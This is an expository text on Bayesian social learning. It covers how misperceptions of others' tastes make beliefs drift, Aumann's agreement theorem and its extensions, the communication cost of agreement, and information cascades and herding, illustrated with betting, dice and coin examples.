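At the betting table of the previous section, half the people always bet on red out of loyalty and the other half follow their own tests. If the box is blue, 65% of all bets are on red. Suppose Carol thinks only 45% of people are loyal. She expects 61.5% of bets to be on red if the box is blue and 83.5% if it is red, so the 65% she sees is still closer to what she expects for blue. As bets accumulate, she becomes certain of the right colour. She would become certain of the wrong colour only if she estimated the loyal share at below about 28%.

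Two features of the example protect her: there are only two possible states, and nobody at the table is influenced by other people's bets. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) shows what can happen without these features.

In their model, the state can be any number in a range, such as the quality of a new product. Each member of a very large population has a type, such as a taste for that kind of product, and receives one private signal about the state at the start. In every later period, each person chooses one of two actions, then meets another person at random and sees what that person chose. A stronger taste or a belief in higher quality makes someone more likely to choose action 1, which here means recommending the product. People update by Bayes' rule, but they may be wrong about how types are distributed. If so, they all share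 the same mistaken view and think everyone knows it to be true.

If agents are right about the distribution of types, almost everyone eventually learns the true state. Tastes vary enough for actions to keep reflecting beliefs, so the population doesn't get stuck in information cascades. Any failure to learn must therefore come from the mistake about types.

Frick and colleagues discuss fake recommendations, among other cases. Suppose a product's quality lies between 0 and 1, and when genuine customers believe it to be *q*, a share *q* of them recommend the product. The seller has planted fake customers who always recommend it. These fakes make up 5% of the population, but everyone thinks they make up only 4%.

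The true quality is 0.30, and people's private signals have led them to believe it is about that. They expect 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.30 = 32.8% of people to recommend the product, but the actual share is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 33.5%. A quality of 0.307 would explain the difference, so they revise their belief to that value. More genuine customers then recommend the product, which raises the share to 34.2%, and people revise their belief again, to 0.315. They keep attributing the extra recommendations to the product, and each upward revision produces more of them.

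| Rounds of revision | Believed quality if the truth is 0.30 | Believed quality if the truth is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 300 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

People end up certain that the quality is 1, whatever it really is. If they had overestimated the number of fakes, they would have become certain of the other extreme.

These numbers come from a simplified version of the model in which people see everyone's actions in each round and replace their old belief. In the full model, they see one action at a time and never rule anything out. Frick and colleagues prove that the full model behaves like the simplified one in the long run, but the number of rounds does not indicate how long the process would take.

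The mistake would matter far less if genuine customers judged the product only by trying it themselves. The share of recommendations would then stay at 33.5%, and an observer who thought 4% of customers were fake would settle on a quality estimate of 0.307.

In the full population, people's beliefs drift because their learning becomes what Frick and colleagues call *decoupled* from the truth. The private signals arrive only once. After that, people learn only from each other's actions, which depend on the product's quality only through what people already believe about it. Write F(θ) for the true share of people whose type is below θ, and F̂(θ) for the share that people suppose. If everyone is certain that the state is ω̂, those below some cutoff type θ*(ω̂) choose action 0. Except at the ends of the range, the belief can last only if people see what they expect to see:

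F̂(θ*(ω̂)) = F(θ*(ω̂))

The true state does not appear in this equation. If people are right about types, every belief satisfies the equation, and their private signals lead them to the correct one. If they are slightly wrong, only one belief may satisfy it, and the population can end up holding that belief whatever the true state is.

Frick and colleagues prove that for any distribution of types and any state, some arbitrarily small misperception of that distribution would make almost everyone certain of that state, regardless of the truth. Such misperceptions are quite specific, and most do less damage. When the true and perceived distributions are both smooth enough, a misperception divides the possible states into a finite number of intervals, and within each interval people always end up certain of the same state.

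The beliefs people settle on depend on the kind of mistake they make. People who underestimate how much tastes vary usually settle on one moderate belief, because they expect the true state of the world to affect others' actions more than it does. Overestimating the variety pushes beliefs to one extreme or the other. Under false consensus, people think others' tastes are closer to their own than they are, and they may disagree permanently. Their average belief can then be far from the truth even if their misperceptions of the population cancel out.

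Watching longer does not usually expose the mistake, because the actions people see in the long run match their expectations exactly, except at the ends of the range.

### What keeps beliefs close to the truth

Beliefs stay near the truth if fresh evidence about the state keeps arriving. Suppose 10% of the genuine customers test the product thoroughly and go by the result, and everyone knows this. In the example with a true quality of 0.30, belief then settles at about 0.37 instead of climbing to 1. If only 1% test it, belief settles at about 0.66. In Frick and colleagues' model, repeated private signals similarly limit the harm from a small misperception, but very weak signals barely help.

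This explains an apparent conflict with *Social Learning with Model Misspecification*, in which Bohren and Hauser find that people still learn the truth if their mistakes about the environment are small enough. In their framework, people act one after another, and either public signals about the state keep arriving or some people always act on their private signals alone. Frick and colleagues attribute the difference in results to this assumption. Even in such models, large mistakes can leave people confident in the wrong state.

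Even a tiny minority can also help everyone else learn if its members know the true distribution of types and exactly how many others misperceive it. These informed people learn the true state and their actions keep reflecting it, so the others come close to the truth too, provided their misperception is small. But if the informed people are slightly wrong about how many others are mistaken, both groups can become certain of the same false state.

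Another remedy is to give people fewer possibilities to consider. If a product can only be safe or unsafe, seeing slightly more recommendations than expected will not change people's minds, because the alternative would explain what they see even less well. The more finely people distinguish between levels of safety, the smaller the mistake that can make their beliefs drift. Frick and colleagues suggest that a central bank might therefore have reason to make deliberately vague announcements. This remedy depends on people seeing only a private sample of actions. When everyone sees all earlier actions, learning can be fragile even with few possibilities.

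People could also avoid modelling each other at all. In *Sequential Naive Learning*, Arieli, Babichenko and Mueller-Frank (2021) study agents who act in turn and know how many earlier agents chose each option. Each agent takes the share who chose an option as the prior probability that it is right, updates on a private signal, and then chooses each option with a probability equal to its posterior. For example, if 7 of 10 earlier bets were on red and an agent's own 70%-accurate test indicated blue, the agent would give each colour a probability of 0.50 and be equally likely to bet on either.

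If everyone follows this rule, the probability that an agent chooses correctly approaches 1 as the sequence grows, even when agents don't know how accurate the others' signals are. The drawback is that each agent sometimes deliberately picks the option she thinks less likely. The agents also all want to match the state, so the result does not show that the rule works when some are loyal bettors or fake customers.

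### When priors or models differ too

A wrong prior does less harm than a wrong view of people's tastes. In Frick and colleagues' model, a population that starts from the same mistaken prior about the state still learns the truth if it is right about people's tastes. Being slightly wrong about the accuracy of private signals leads to only a slight error. In the long run, people in the model rely on each other's actions, so interpreting those actions correctly matters most.

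Priors that differ from person to person are harder to deal with, because they could explain almost any lasting disagreement. In *Learning under Diverse World Views*, Mailath and Samuelson (2020) therefore let people differ in their models of the world instead. Each person attends to some of the relevant variables and ignores the rest. One financial analyst may study a company's debts and profits, for example, while another studies only past movements in its share price. Each person knows the correct probability of each outcome given the variables in their own model, as if from an unlimited record of past cases, but never considers changing the model.

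One of their examples has two variables that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an event that occurs only if both are 1. Suppose a new café succeeds only if its coffee and its location are both good. Ann thinks only the coffee matters, and knows that half of all cafés with good coffee succeed. Bob thinks only the location matters, and knows that half of all well-placed cafés succeed. Ann tastes the coffee, finds it good and puts the chance of success at 1/2. Bob visits the site, finds it good and also says 1/2.

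Ann and Bob's combined evidence makes success certain, but telling each other their probabilities doesn't help. Ann can work out from Bob's answer that the location is good, but she thinks location is irrelevant, and it isn't evidence about the coffee. Bob ignores her answer for the same reason, so they agree on the wrong probability, 1/2. If the location had been bad, Bob would have said 0 and Ann 1/2, and neither would have changed their answer.

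Mailath and Samuelson show that exchanging beliefs will often fail to bring people to the same belief unless the differences between their models are trivial. The belief that a complete model would support often lies outside the range of everyone's beliefs, so no average of those beliefs could recover it. Ann and Bob exchange exact probabilities, which reveal more than most actions would.

When people's models overlap enough, their beliefs end up close together, even if each model also contains some bizarre element of its own. Under further conditions, the average belief comes close to the one a complete model would support, even when the evidence is widely scattered. People's evidence and models can differ, as long as their models lead them to interpret the evidence in much the same way.

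## Do agents who watch each other come to agree?

In the café example, Ann and Bob told each other their exact probabilities and still missed the truth, because their models of the world had too little in common. Suppose instead that agents start from the same prior, update by Bayes' rule and make no mistakes about one another. Can they know each other's beliefs and still disagree?

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and the probability that each now gives to some event is common knowledge between them, then the two probabilities are equal. This holds even if their evidence is quite different and neither knows what the other has seen.

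It doesn't matter how the probabilities became known. Ann and Bob could say them aloud or reveal them by publicly picking numbers under the squared-distance penalty described earlier.

### Why common knowledge forces agreement

Aumann gives a small example in which two people know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In a version with a four-sided die, a referee rolls the die out of sight. He tells Ann whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and he tells Bob only whether it is a 4. Both know these rules. They want to know whether the number is either 1 or 4.

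The die lands on 1. Ann knows that it shows 1 or 2, so she gives an end number (1 or 4) a probability of 1/2. Bob knows that it shows 1, 2 or 3, so he gives it 1/3. Ann can work out Bob's probability, because she knows he has been told the die doesn't show 4. Bob can work out Ann's, because she would give 1/2 whether she knew the die showed 1 or 2 or knew it showed 3 or 4. But as far as Bob knows, the die might show 3. Ann would then be unsure whether it showed 3 or 4, and so unsure whether Bob's probability was 1/3 or 1. Bob therefore doesn't know that Ann knows his probability, so his probability isn't common knowledge.

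A fact is common knowledge only if it holds for every number in a collection built up from the true number. The collection includes the true number, every number that Ann or Bob considers possible, every number that either would consider possible if one of those were true, and so on. From 1, Bob's uncertainty leads to 3, and from 3, Ann's leads to 4. The collection here contains all four numbers.

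The proof relies on the fact that this collection divides exactly into groups of numbers that Ann can't tell apart, and also into groups that Bob can't tell apart. If it is common knowledge that Ann's probability is *q*, then her probability is *q* in every one of her groups. The probability over the whole collection is a weighted average of the probabilities in her groups, so it must also be *q*. The same reasoning shows that Bob's probability equals the probability over the whole collection. Since Ann and Bob have the same prior, that probability is the same for both of them, so they agree.

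In the die example, Ann's probability is 1/2 in both of her groups. Bob's is 1/3 in one group and 1 in the other, which also average to 1/2 (3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1). Because Bob's probability differs between his groups, it is not common knowledge, and he and Ann can continue to disagree.

### Reaching agreement by taking turns

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed how two people can arrive at common knowledge of each other's probabilities for an event. The people take turns revealing their current probabilities, and each updates on what the other reveals. If they have a common prior and the number of possibilities is finite, they always end up at the same probability.

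Suppose Bob announces his 1/3. Everyone now knows that the die doesn't show 4. Ann already knew that, so she still says 1/2. If the die had shown 3, she would have worked that out from Bob's announcement and said 0. Bob can therefore infer from her 1/2 that the number is 1 or 2, and he moves to 1/2 too. He learned from Ann's probability staying the same, much as the children in the muddy children puzzle learn from each other's failure to stand up.

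The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2015) explains in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* why the process has to end. While Ann and Bob still disagree, either Ann's announcement or Bob's must sharpen what the other person would know in some possible case. With finitely many cases, this can happen only finitely often.

Agreement may take a while, though. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two people can repeat the same conflicting probabilities for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. The two people can also seem to agree and then both change their minds. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives an example that can be described using 80 boxes in a grid. A referee picks a box at random and tells Ann its row and Bob its column. Ann and Bob want to know whether the box is red inside.

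| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 9 red, 3 blue | none | 24 blue |
| Row 2 | none | 3 red | 9 blue |
| Row 3 | 24 blue | 8 red | none |

The box comes from row 1, column 1. Ann says 1/4, and Bob learns nothing from this because a quarter of the boxes in every row are red. Bob also says 1/4. He would have been certain of red if the box were in column 2, and of blue if it were in column 3, so Ann now knows that it is in column 1. She changes her answer to 9/12, or 3/4. Bob can tell from this that the box is in row 1, so he changes his answer to 3/4 too. An onlooker who heard only the first exchange would have thought they had settled on 1/4.

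Almost any finite sequence of stated probabilities could provably be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational people with a common prior. The one exception is that once one person is certain, the other must agree at once. A record of two people contradicting each other therefore doesn't show that either is irrational.

Agents often can't tell how much evidence a probability is based on either. In another of Aumann's examples, two people toss a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. One gets three heads in four tosses and gives heads on the next toss a probability of 2/3. The other gets one head in four and says 1/3. They would have given the same probabilities after a single toss, 2/3 if it landed heads and 1/3 if it landed tails. So if neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, each may give more weight to their own tosses. Their probabilities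 may still differ after they first exchange them, but will become equal if they keep updating and exchanging them.

### When only actions are visible

Most actions reveal less than an exact probability. Jonathan Cave (1983) and Michael Bacharach (1985) independently extended Aumann's theorem to actions of any kind. *Counterfactuals in “agreeing to disagree” type results* (Tarbush, 2016) sets out the conditions in Bacharach's version. The agents must be *like-minded*, meaning they would take the same action if they had the same information. Their shared decision rule must also satisfy the *sure-thing principle*, which says that if an agent would take some action whichever of several mutually exclusive facts she learned, she also takes it when she knows only that one of those facts is true. In Tarbush's example, someone who carries an umbrella in heavy rain and also in strong sun should carry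 one when she knows only that the weather will be one or the other. Under these conditions, agents whose actions are common knowledge all take the same action.

Betting on the likelier colour satisfies the sure-thing principle, apart from complications with ties. If Ann would think red likelier after each of several possible test results, she also thinks red likelier when she knows only that one of those results came up. So Ann and Bob can't have common knowledge that she is betting on red and he on blue. Even when their bets match, they may differ in how confident they are.

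Some sensible rules break the principle. Suppose Ann and Bob both run a test when they are unsure whether a box is red or blue inside, and skip it when they are sure. Ann has looked inside the box and Bob hasn't, and this is common knowledge. Ann skips the test and Bob runs it, although they follow the same rule. Ann would skip the test if she knew the box was red or if she knew it was blue, but not if she knew only that it was one of the two. The value of a test depends on what the agent already knows as well as on the colour. Agents who watch each other gather information can therefore have good reason to keep acting differently.

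Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected in 1990 that the two conditions make no sense in the models that Cave and Bacharach used. In these models an agent always knows what she knows and what she doesn't. If the umbrella carrier always finds out the weather, the model contains no situation in which she doesn't know it, so it can't specify what she would do in that case. Like-mindedness has the same problem because it requires applying Ann's rule to Bob's information. That information includes facts about what Bob himself knows and doesn't know, so Ann could have exactly the same information only if everything the two of them knew were already common knowledge.

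The objection is to the reasoning behind the theorem, which several authors have since repaired. Tarbush adds hypothetical situations in which one agent secretly knows less than she actually does, while everyone else's beliefs stay the same. Aumann and Hart, in *Agreeing on Decisions*, give another formulation that avoids the flaw.

Samet (2010), in *Agreeing to disagree*, compares what two agents know in the same situation rather than what one agent knows in different situations. His example is two detectives from the same police academy who collect evidence together until five o'clock, when one goes home and the other keeps working. If the detective at home knows what his colleague has decided, and knows that she knows at least as much as he does, he should decide the same, because he would have reached her conclusion from her evidence.

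Samet then adds a third detective from the academy, who knows only what is common knowledge between the other two. If their decisions are common knowledge, he knows both. He also knows that each colleague is at least as well informed as he is. He should therefore decide as the first does and also as the second does, so the two must have made the same decision. The proof requires that the first two would not change their decisions on hearing about him, which is reasonable because he knows nothing that they don't.

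### Agreeing without learning the truth

Ann sees one of two tossed fair coins, Bob sees the other, and both want to know whether the coins match. Whatever Ann sees, the other coin is equally likely to match hers or not, so she says the probability of a match is 1/2, and so does Bob. They agree at once, and their agreement is common knowledge, but they learn nothing because each knew in advance what the other would say. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known whether the coins matched.

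Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2013), in *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning*, describe the same problem for any number of people. Each person sees the result of a different fair coin toss and estimates the probability that the total number of heads is odd. Everyone's estimate is 1/2, however large the group.

When agents reveal exact probabilities, they usually reveal their evidence too. Suppose two coins each land heads 51% of the time, and Ann sees only one of them. She would give a match a probability of 0.51 after seeing heads and 0.49 after seeing tails, so her answer would reveal how her coin landed. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed that, with probability 1, two people who tell each other their probabilities reach in a single step the probability they would have reached by sharing all their evidence.

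Agents who watch each other's actions may still not learn what the others know. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a coin that lands heads 40% of the time, each seeing only their own, and bet at even odds on whether both coins are heads. Ann bets against it whatever she sees, because the probability is 40% if her coin is heads and zero if it is tails. Bob does the same, so their bets reveal nothing about their coins, however often they repeat them. When both coins land heads, which happens 16% of the time, both people lose a bet they could have won by sharing what they saw. Small changes to the 40% don't affect how they bet.

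### When large groups get it right

Mossel and colleagues found conditions under which agreement does mean the group has pooled its evidence. In their model, the state has two equally likely values, and each agent has one private signal. The signals are independent given the state, like the box tests in the earlier examples. If the agents reach common knowledge of a shared probability, by any process, that probability is the one someone who saw every signal would hold.

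The reason is that an agent who has settled on the shared probability has already taken her own signal into account. Among all the cases in which the group settles on that probability, the strength of her signal is therefore uncorrelated with the probability that the pooled evidence would support. The same is true of every agent's signal, and so of the sum of the signals' log odds. That sum is the pooled evidence, and the probability it supports rises with it, so the sum and that probability can be uncorrelated only if the sum doesn't vary. The shared probability must then already reflect all the pooled evidence.

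The chance that such a group picks the wrong state falls exponentially as the group grows. If the signals are merely uncorrelated given the state, the chance of error is at most 4D/(n + D), where *n* is the number of agents and *D* measures how noisy their signals are. Neither result applies to the coin examples, because once the answer is given, Ann's coin determines Bob's.

Common knowledge of actions guarantees much less. Mossel and colleagues describe a population in which each person has a private signal that is right two-thirds of the time. A "Senate" of 100 members share their signals and choose, and everyone else sees the choice. Everyone follows the senators because their choice rests on far more evidence than one private signal. The whole population then agrees, but it is no more likely to be right than the senators alone.

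The loss is easier to see with a Senate of five. The majority of five such signals is wrong 21% of the time (51/243). An outsider should still follow the Senate, because her own signal is wrong 33% of the time. A population of a million would therefore end up wrong 21% of the time, even though its combined signals would make the answer almost certain. This is closely related to an information cascade.

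There are two ways to avoid this. One is for private signals to have no upper limit on their strength. A few people in a large population will then have strong enough evidence to act differently from the Senate if it is wrong, and others can learn from what they do. Mossel and colleagues prove that common knowledge of actions is then enough for large groups to learn the truth, whatever process they use.

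The other way depends on who watches whom. If people choose repeatedly and see their neighbours' choices in a connected network where all watching is mutual, large groups learn the truth even from weak signals, as long as the signals vary smoothly enough that nobody is ever exactly undecided. Mutual watching matters because it prevents a small group from influencing everyone while paying attention to almost no one outside it. A "royal family" of five who watch each other, and whom everyone else watches, can mislead a population of any size, even if one of the five also watches a commoner. These results about actions concern groups that grow without limit, and they don't give the size a group needs to learn the truth.

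### What agreement costs

A guarantee that two people will agree eventually is of little use if it takes them a lifetime. Aaronson expected this to be the flaw in Aumann's theorem when he began work on the question, and found otherwise. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, shows that for two agents to agree to within ε, except with probability δ, they need to exchange on the order of

1/(δε²)

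messages, and that messages of two bits each are enough. To agree to within 0.1 with 90% probability takes about 1/(0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor. To agree to within 0.01 takes a hundred times as many. The amount that each agent knows does not appear in the formula.

The bound is easiest to derive when the agents announce their exact estimates. After each announcement, the listener forms a new estimate from the announced number and her own evidence. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the square of the new estimate exceeds the square of the announced one by the average squared gap between the two. If the gap is larger than ε with probability at least δ, the average square rises by at least δε². Since estimates lie between 0 and 1, the average square cannot exceed 1, so at most 1/(δε²) announcements can be followed by such a rise.

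Agents can need far more communication to find out the truth than to agree. If each agent knows *n* bits and the answer depends on all of them in an arbitrary way, even estimating it to within 0.1 generally takes on the order of *n* bits of conversation. The two people with the coins are an extreme case, because they agree before exchanging any bits.

For *N* agents in a network where the longest route between any two has *d* steps, the bound becomes Nd²/(δε²). Computation is a bigger obstacle than communication, since Aaronson's method for agents with limited computing power to imitate ideal Bayesians takes time that grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he admits is impractical. The bounds also assume messages designed to convey an estimate, so they aren't guaranteed to hold for agents who only see each other bet. In the example with the 40% coins, no number of bets is enough.

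### Must everyone start from the same prior?

Real disagreements rarely look like the ones in these theorems. Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers by 2050 a probability of 5%, and Alice, having heard this, says 90%. Aaronson points out that if they meet Aumann's conditions, Alice should expect Bob's reply to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, but she shouldn't be able to predict whether it will be above or below her own estimate. In practice, people can usually predict that the other person will stay on the same side of their own view as before. So at least one of the conditions must fail, and economists have argued most about the common prior.

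Aumann took the assumption from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people who had always received exactly the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann conceded that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. He didn't think this evidence was conclusive, because people may respect each other's judgement in general and still suspect each other of systematic biases.

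Morris's doubts, described earlier, are more fundamental, because he questions whether people need to share priors any more than they share tastes. Faruk Gul raised a different problem in 1998. A model can describe people's current beliefs about the world and each other even if they have always had private information, and it is then unclear what sharing a prior would mean. Aumann replied that the assumption of a shared prior can be understood in terms of present beliefs. With finitely many possibilities, people share a prior exactly when there is no bet between them for which it is common knowledge that each expects to gain.

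Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson have challenged the idea that people may rationally keep different priors. In Aaronson's account of their argument, whatever made two people's priors differ, such as their friends or kindergarten teachers, counts as an experience, and they had the same prior before it. The difference might ultimately come from their genes, but someone who knows that she would hold the opposite opinion if she had different genes has little reason to trust the one she has. In Hanson's later formal version, people who agree closely enough about how they came to have their priors must have the same priors. To keep a different prior, a person has to believe that the process that produced hers tracked the truth in a way that the other person's did not.

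Sometimes that belief is reasonable, for instance if one of them grew up in a cult. When it isn't, Hanson's argument gives people a reason to revise their priors, but it doesn't show that they have.

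## Why can watching others stop teaching anything?

In the previous section, the Senate and the royal family misled everyone else because it made sense to follow them. People can be misled in the same way without any privileged group, because they act one after another and it makes sense to copy those who went before. Abhijit Banerjee and, independently, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described such information cascades in 1992, the latter in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

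### How two bets can settle the matter

Suppose the people at the betting table bet in a fixed order, and each sees all the earlier bets. (A later section covers people who can choose when to bet, and who therefore also reveal something by waiting.) As before, everyone starts at 0.50 and runs one private test that is right 70% of the time. Anyone who finds the two colours equally likely bets on the colour her own test indicated.

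Ann bets first. Her test comes out red, so she bets on red. If Bob's test is also red, he bets on red. If it is blue, the two results cancel out, and he follows his own test and bets on blue. Either way, his bet reveals his result.

Suppose he bets on red. Carol now gives red a probability of 0.845 before she runs her test. A blue result would lower that only to 0.70, so she bets on red whatever her test shows. Dan knows this, so he learns nothing from her bet. He therefore also starts from 0.845, and he and everyone after him bet on red whatever their own tests show.

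On the log odds scale, one test can move a belief by 0.85, and the two red bets have moved the public belief by 1.69, so no single test can bring it back to zero. If Ann and Bob had bet on different colours, their bets would have cancelled and Carol would have been in Ann's position. A cascade therefore starts as soon as one colour is two bets ahead.

To find out how often the group settles on the wrong colour, suppose the box is blue and take the bettors in pairs. Both tests come out red with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which starts a cascade on red. Both come out blue with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which starts one on blue. Otherwise the two bets cancel and the next pair starts afresh. The probability that the group ends up on red is therefore

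0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 15.5%

This calculation does not depend on the size of the group. A cascade begins after 3.4 bets on average, and the chance that ten people bet without starting one is 1.3% (0.42 to the fifth power). If 101 people pooled their tests and went with the majority, their chance of error would be less than 1 in 10,000.

The public belief stays at 0.845 however many people join the cascade, and everyone can work out that the group has a 15.5% chance of being wrong, so nobody is overconfident. Each person does better by copying than by following her own test, which would be wrong 30% of the time. But her copying hurts the people after her, who would have learned something from her choice if she had followed her test.

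The result depends somewhat on how people break ties. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' example, someone who finds both options equally good tosses a coin. Bob might then bet on red despite a blue test, so two red bets raise the public belief only to about 0.75. A blue test would lower Carol's belief to 0.57, but she would still bet on red. Cascades start sooner and on weaker evidence under this rule, so more of them are wrong.

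| Accuracy of each test | One person alone is wrong | Group is wrong, ties follow own test | Group is wrong, ties follow a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 30.8% | 36.8% |
| 70% | 30% | 15.5% | 24.7% |
| 80% | 20% | 5.9% | 14.3% |
| 90% | 10% | 1.2% | 6.0% |

Cascades can also start when there are more than two possible signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that one will almost certainly start eventually if the number of possible signals is finite, everyone's signals are equally informative, and stronger signals consistently favour the same action. They also assume that people who knew the truth would not be indifferent between the options. If people kept relying on their own signals for long enough, their actions would reveal the truth almost perfectly, and one more signal could not outweigh that evidence.

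### Why a cascade is easy to start and easy to break

Small differences early in the sequence can have large effects. Suppose Ann's test is 71% accurate and everyone else's is 70% accurate. If she bets on red and Bob's test comes out blue, he still thinks red is slightly more likely. He copies her, and so does everyone else, so the whole group is wrong 29% of the time. If Ann's test is only 69% accurate, Bob follows his own test, and the group ends up wrong about 20% of the time. Everyone after Bob would be better off if Ann had the slightly worse test.

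Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that a group may do better when its best-informed members act last, although they doubt that people would adopt this order on their own. In many military courts the lowest-ranking officer votes first, perhaps to keep junior officers from following their superiors.

A public announcement before anyone acts can also do harm. If everyone saw the result of a public test that was 71% accurate, they would all follow it and nobody's private test would influence the group. The early bettors would gain slightly, but the later ones would lose the benefit of the others' tests.

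Once a cascade has begun, new public information can only help, because new bets convey nothing, and a little of it can break the cascade. Suppose a million people have bet on red and a public test then comes out blue. Their bets contain no more evidence than the first two, so a public test as accurate as a private one cancels half of that evidence. The next person's own test then matters again, and she bets on blue if it comes out blue. If people break ties by tossing a coin, even a public test that is 60% accurate is enough to change her bet in this way.

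This fragility distinguishes cascades from other kinds of conformity. When people conform because others punish deviation, or because a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, a larger crowd's behaviour is harder to change. In a cascade, people are no more certain after a million have joined than they were at the start, provided everyone understands why the others joined.

A few public tests can therefore greatly improve a group's chances of reaching a correct cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for private tests that are 75% accurate, with ties broken by a coin flip. Without public tests, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. With an average of one public test per thousand people, as accurate as a private one, this rises to 86%. With an average of ten per thousand, it rises to 98%.

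They also suggest real cases, though these are harder to interpret. In a New Mexico village, the share of growers who planted a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. Two years later the share had fallen to 3%, after the villagers decided the corn tasted worse. The reversal fits a fragile cascade, but growers who had simply tried the corn and disliked it would have behaved the same way.

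### Signals strong enough to break ranks

In the betting example, every test shifts the log odds by 0.85, so no private signal can be stronger than that. Economists call signals *bounded* if no signal can shift the log odds by more than some fixed amount, and *unbounded* if, for any public belief, there is a chance, however small, of a signal strong enough to outweigh it.

In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, Smith and Sørensen (2000) distinguish a *herd*, in which everyone from some point on takes the same action, from a *cascade*, in which people would take that action whatever their signals. Members of a herd may still be using their signals, but none happens to receive one strong enough to change her action. In the basic model, where everyone wants the same thing, a group can end up in a wrong herd only if signals are bounded. If signals are unbounded, the group eventually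 herds on the right action, even though a cascade may never start.

To see why, suppose that each test gives a number instead of a colour. The readings are normally distributed around +1 if the box is red and −1 if it is blue, with enough spread that the sign is right 70% of the time. Extreme readings are rare but give strong evidence of the box's colour.

Suppose the box is blue, but earlier bets have brought the public belief in red to 0.845. A person will bet on blue only if her reading is below about −3.1. This happens 14% of the time if the box is blue and 1.6% of the time if it is red. A blue bet is therefore strong evidence for blue, and sooner or later someone will make one. Red bets also remain slightly informative, because they rule out readings below about −3.1.

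But the corrections become rarer as the public belief becomes firmer. If the public belief in red reached 0.982, only about 1 person in 2,000 would go against the herd even if the box was blue. Learning never stops in this model, but it can become extremely slow. Smith and Sørensen show that when a herd on the right choice is eventually certain to form and no signal is conclusive, the average time until it starts is infinite, because very long delays are common enough.

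Huang (2024), in *Learning About Informativeness*, mentions a remedy from later work by Arieli and colleagues. If people slightly underestimate the quality of others' information, they give their own signals more weight, so their actions reveal more. The average number of people who choose wrongly can then be finite.

### Actions fine enough to show a belief

Cascades also depend on coarse actions. Carol's belief is 0.927 after a red test and 0.70 after a blue one, but she can express only "red" or "blue". If she could name any number under the squared-distance penalty described earlier, Dan could work out her test result, and every test would add to the public belief.

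A moderate number of options does nearly as well. Suppose people must name a multiple of 0.1. After two red results, Carol would name 0.9 if her own test was also red and 0.7 if it wasn't, so her choice still reveals her test. Learning stops only when one colour leads by five tests, because the next person would then name the same number whatever her test showed.

| What people can choose | Lead at which a cascade starts | Chance that the cascade is wrong |
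|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | 2 | 15.5% |
| Multiples of 0.1 | 5 | 1.4% |
| Multiples of 0.01 | 8 | 0.1% |
| Any number from 0 to 1 | Never | No cascade |

Bikhchandani and colleagues report that Lee published a proof of a general version of this result in 1993. When people can choose from a continuous range of actions, their behaviour typically converges on the right one.

The payoffs matter too. In Banerjee's model, agents can also choose from a continuous range of options, but only one has any payoff. Someone who leans towards one option but has some evidence for another gains nothing by choosing a point between them. She has to pick one of the two, so others can't tell from her choice how close the decision was, and herds can form on the wrong option. Extra options can even make matters worse, as the earlier example with the choices 0, ½ and 1 showed.

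### When people keep using their signals and still learn nothing

Differences in taste can stop learning without a cascade. Suppose half the people win a prize for betting on the right colour of a box and the other half for betting on the wrong colour, and nobody can tell who is in which half. If everyone bets according to her own test, which is right 70% of the time, half of all bets are on red when the box is red (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) and half are on red when it is blue (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7), so the bets give an observer no information about the box.

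Smith and Sørensen call this *confounded learning*. They show that a group may reach this state even if its members' actions were informative at first, because the public belief can settle at a level where the different types' responses cancel out. By contrast, people who act erratically, like the loyal bettors in an earlier section, do not change what the others learn in the long run, as long as everyone knows how common such people are.

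With more than two possible states, even unbounded signals may not be enough for learning. In *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, Kartik, Lee and colleagues argue that economists had concentrated on the strength of signals because they mostly studied models with two states, where learning requires unbounded signals whatever people want. With more states, what people want also matters. The paper's condition for learning is, roughly, that someone can always receive a signal that would make her abandon a wrong action.

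Huang studies a group whose members can't be sure their signals are useful. Either everyone's signals come from an informative source or they are all noise. In her main example, an informative source gives signals with a variance of 1, centred on +1 in one state and −1 in the other. An uninformative source gives signals centred on 0 in both states.

Huang asks whether an outsider who sees only people's actions could ever tell an informative source from a useless one. If the useless source's readings have a variance above 1, extreme readings keep appearing and people keep switching between the two actions, which reveals that the source is useless. If the variance is below 1, extreme readings are so rare that people may settle on one action, as they would with an informative source, and the outsider then can't tell the two apart. If the source is informative, everyone ends up choosing correctly,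 but the public belief never reaches certainty, because noise might have produced the same agreement.

### Why a bigger group may not learn much faster

In the models so far, each person receives one signal and acts once, but colleagues, traders and neighbours usually keep receiving evidence and watching each other. Suppose everyone at the table now runs a fresh 70% test every period, bets again on the same box, and then sees all the others' bets. Each person's own tests would eventually show her the colour, so nobody can stay wrong for ever, and the question becomes how fast the group learns.

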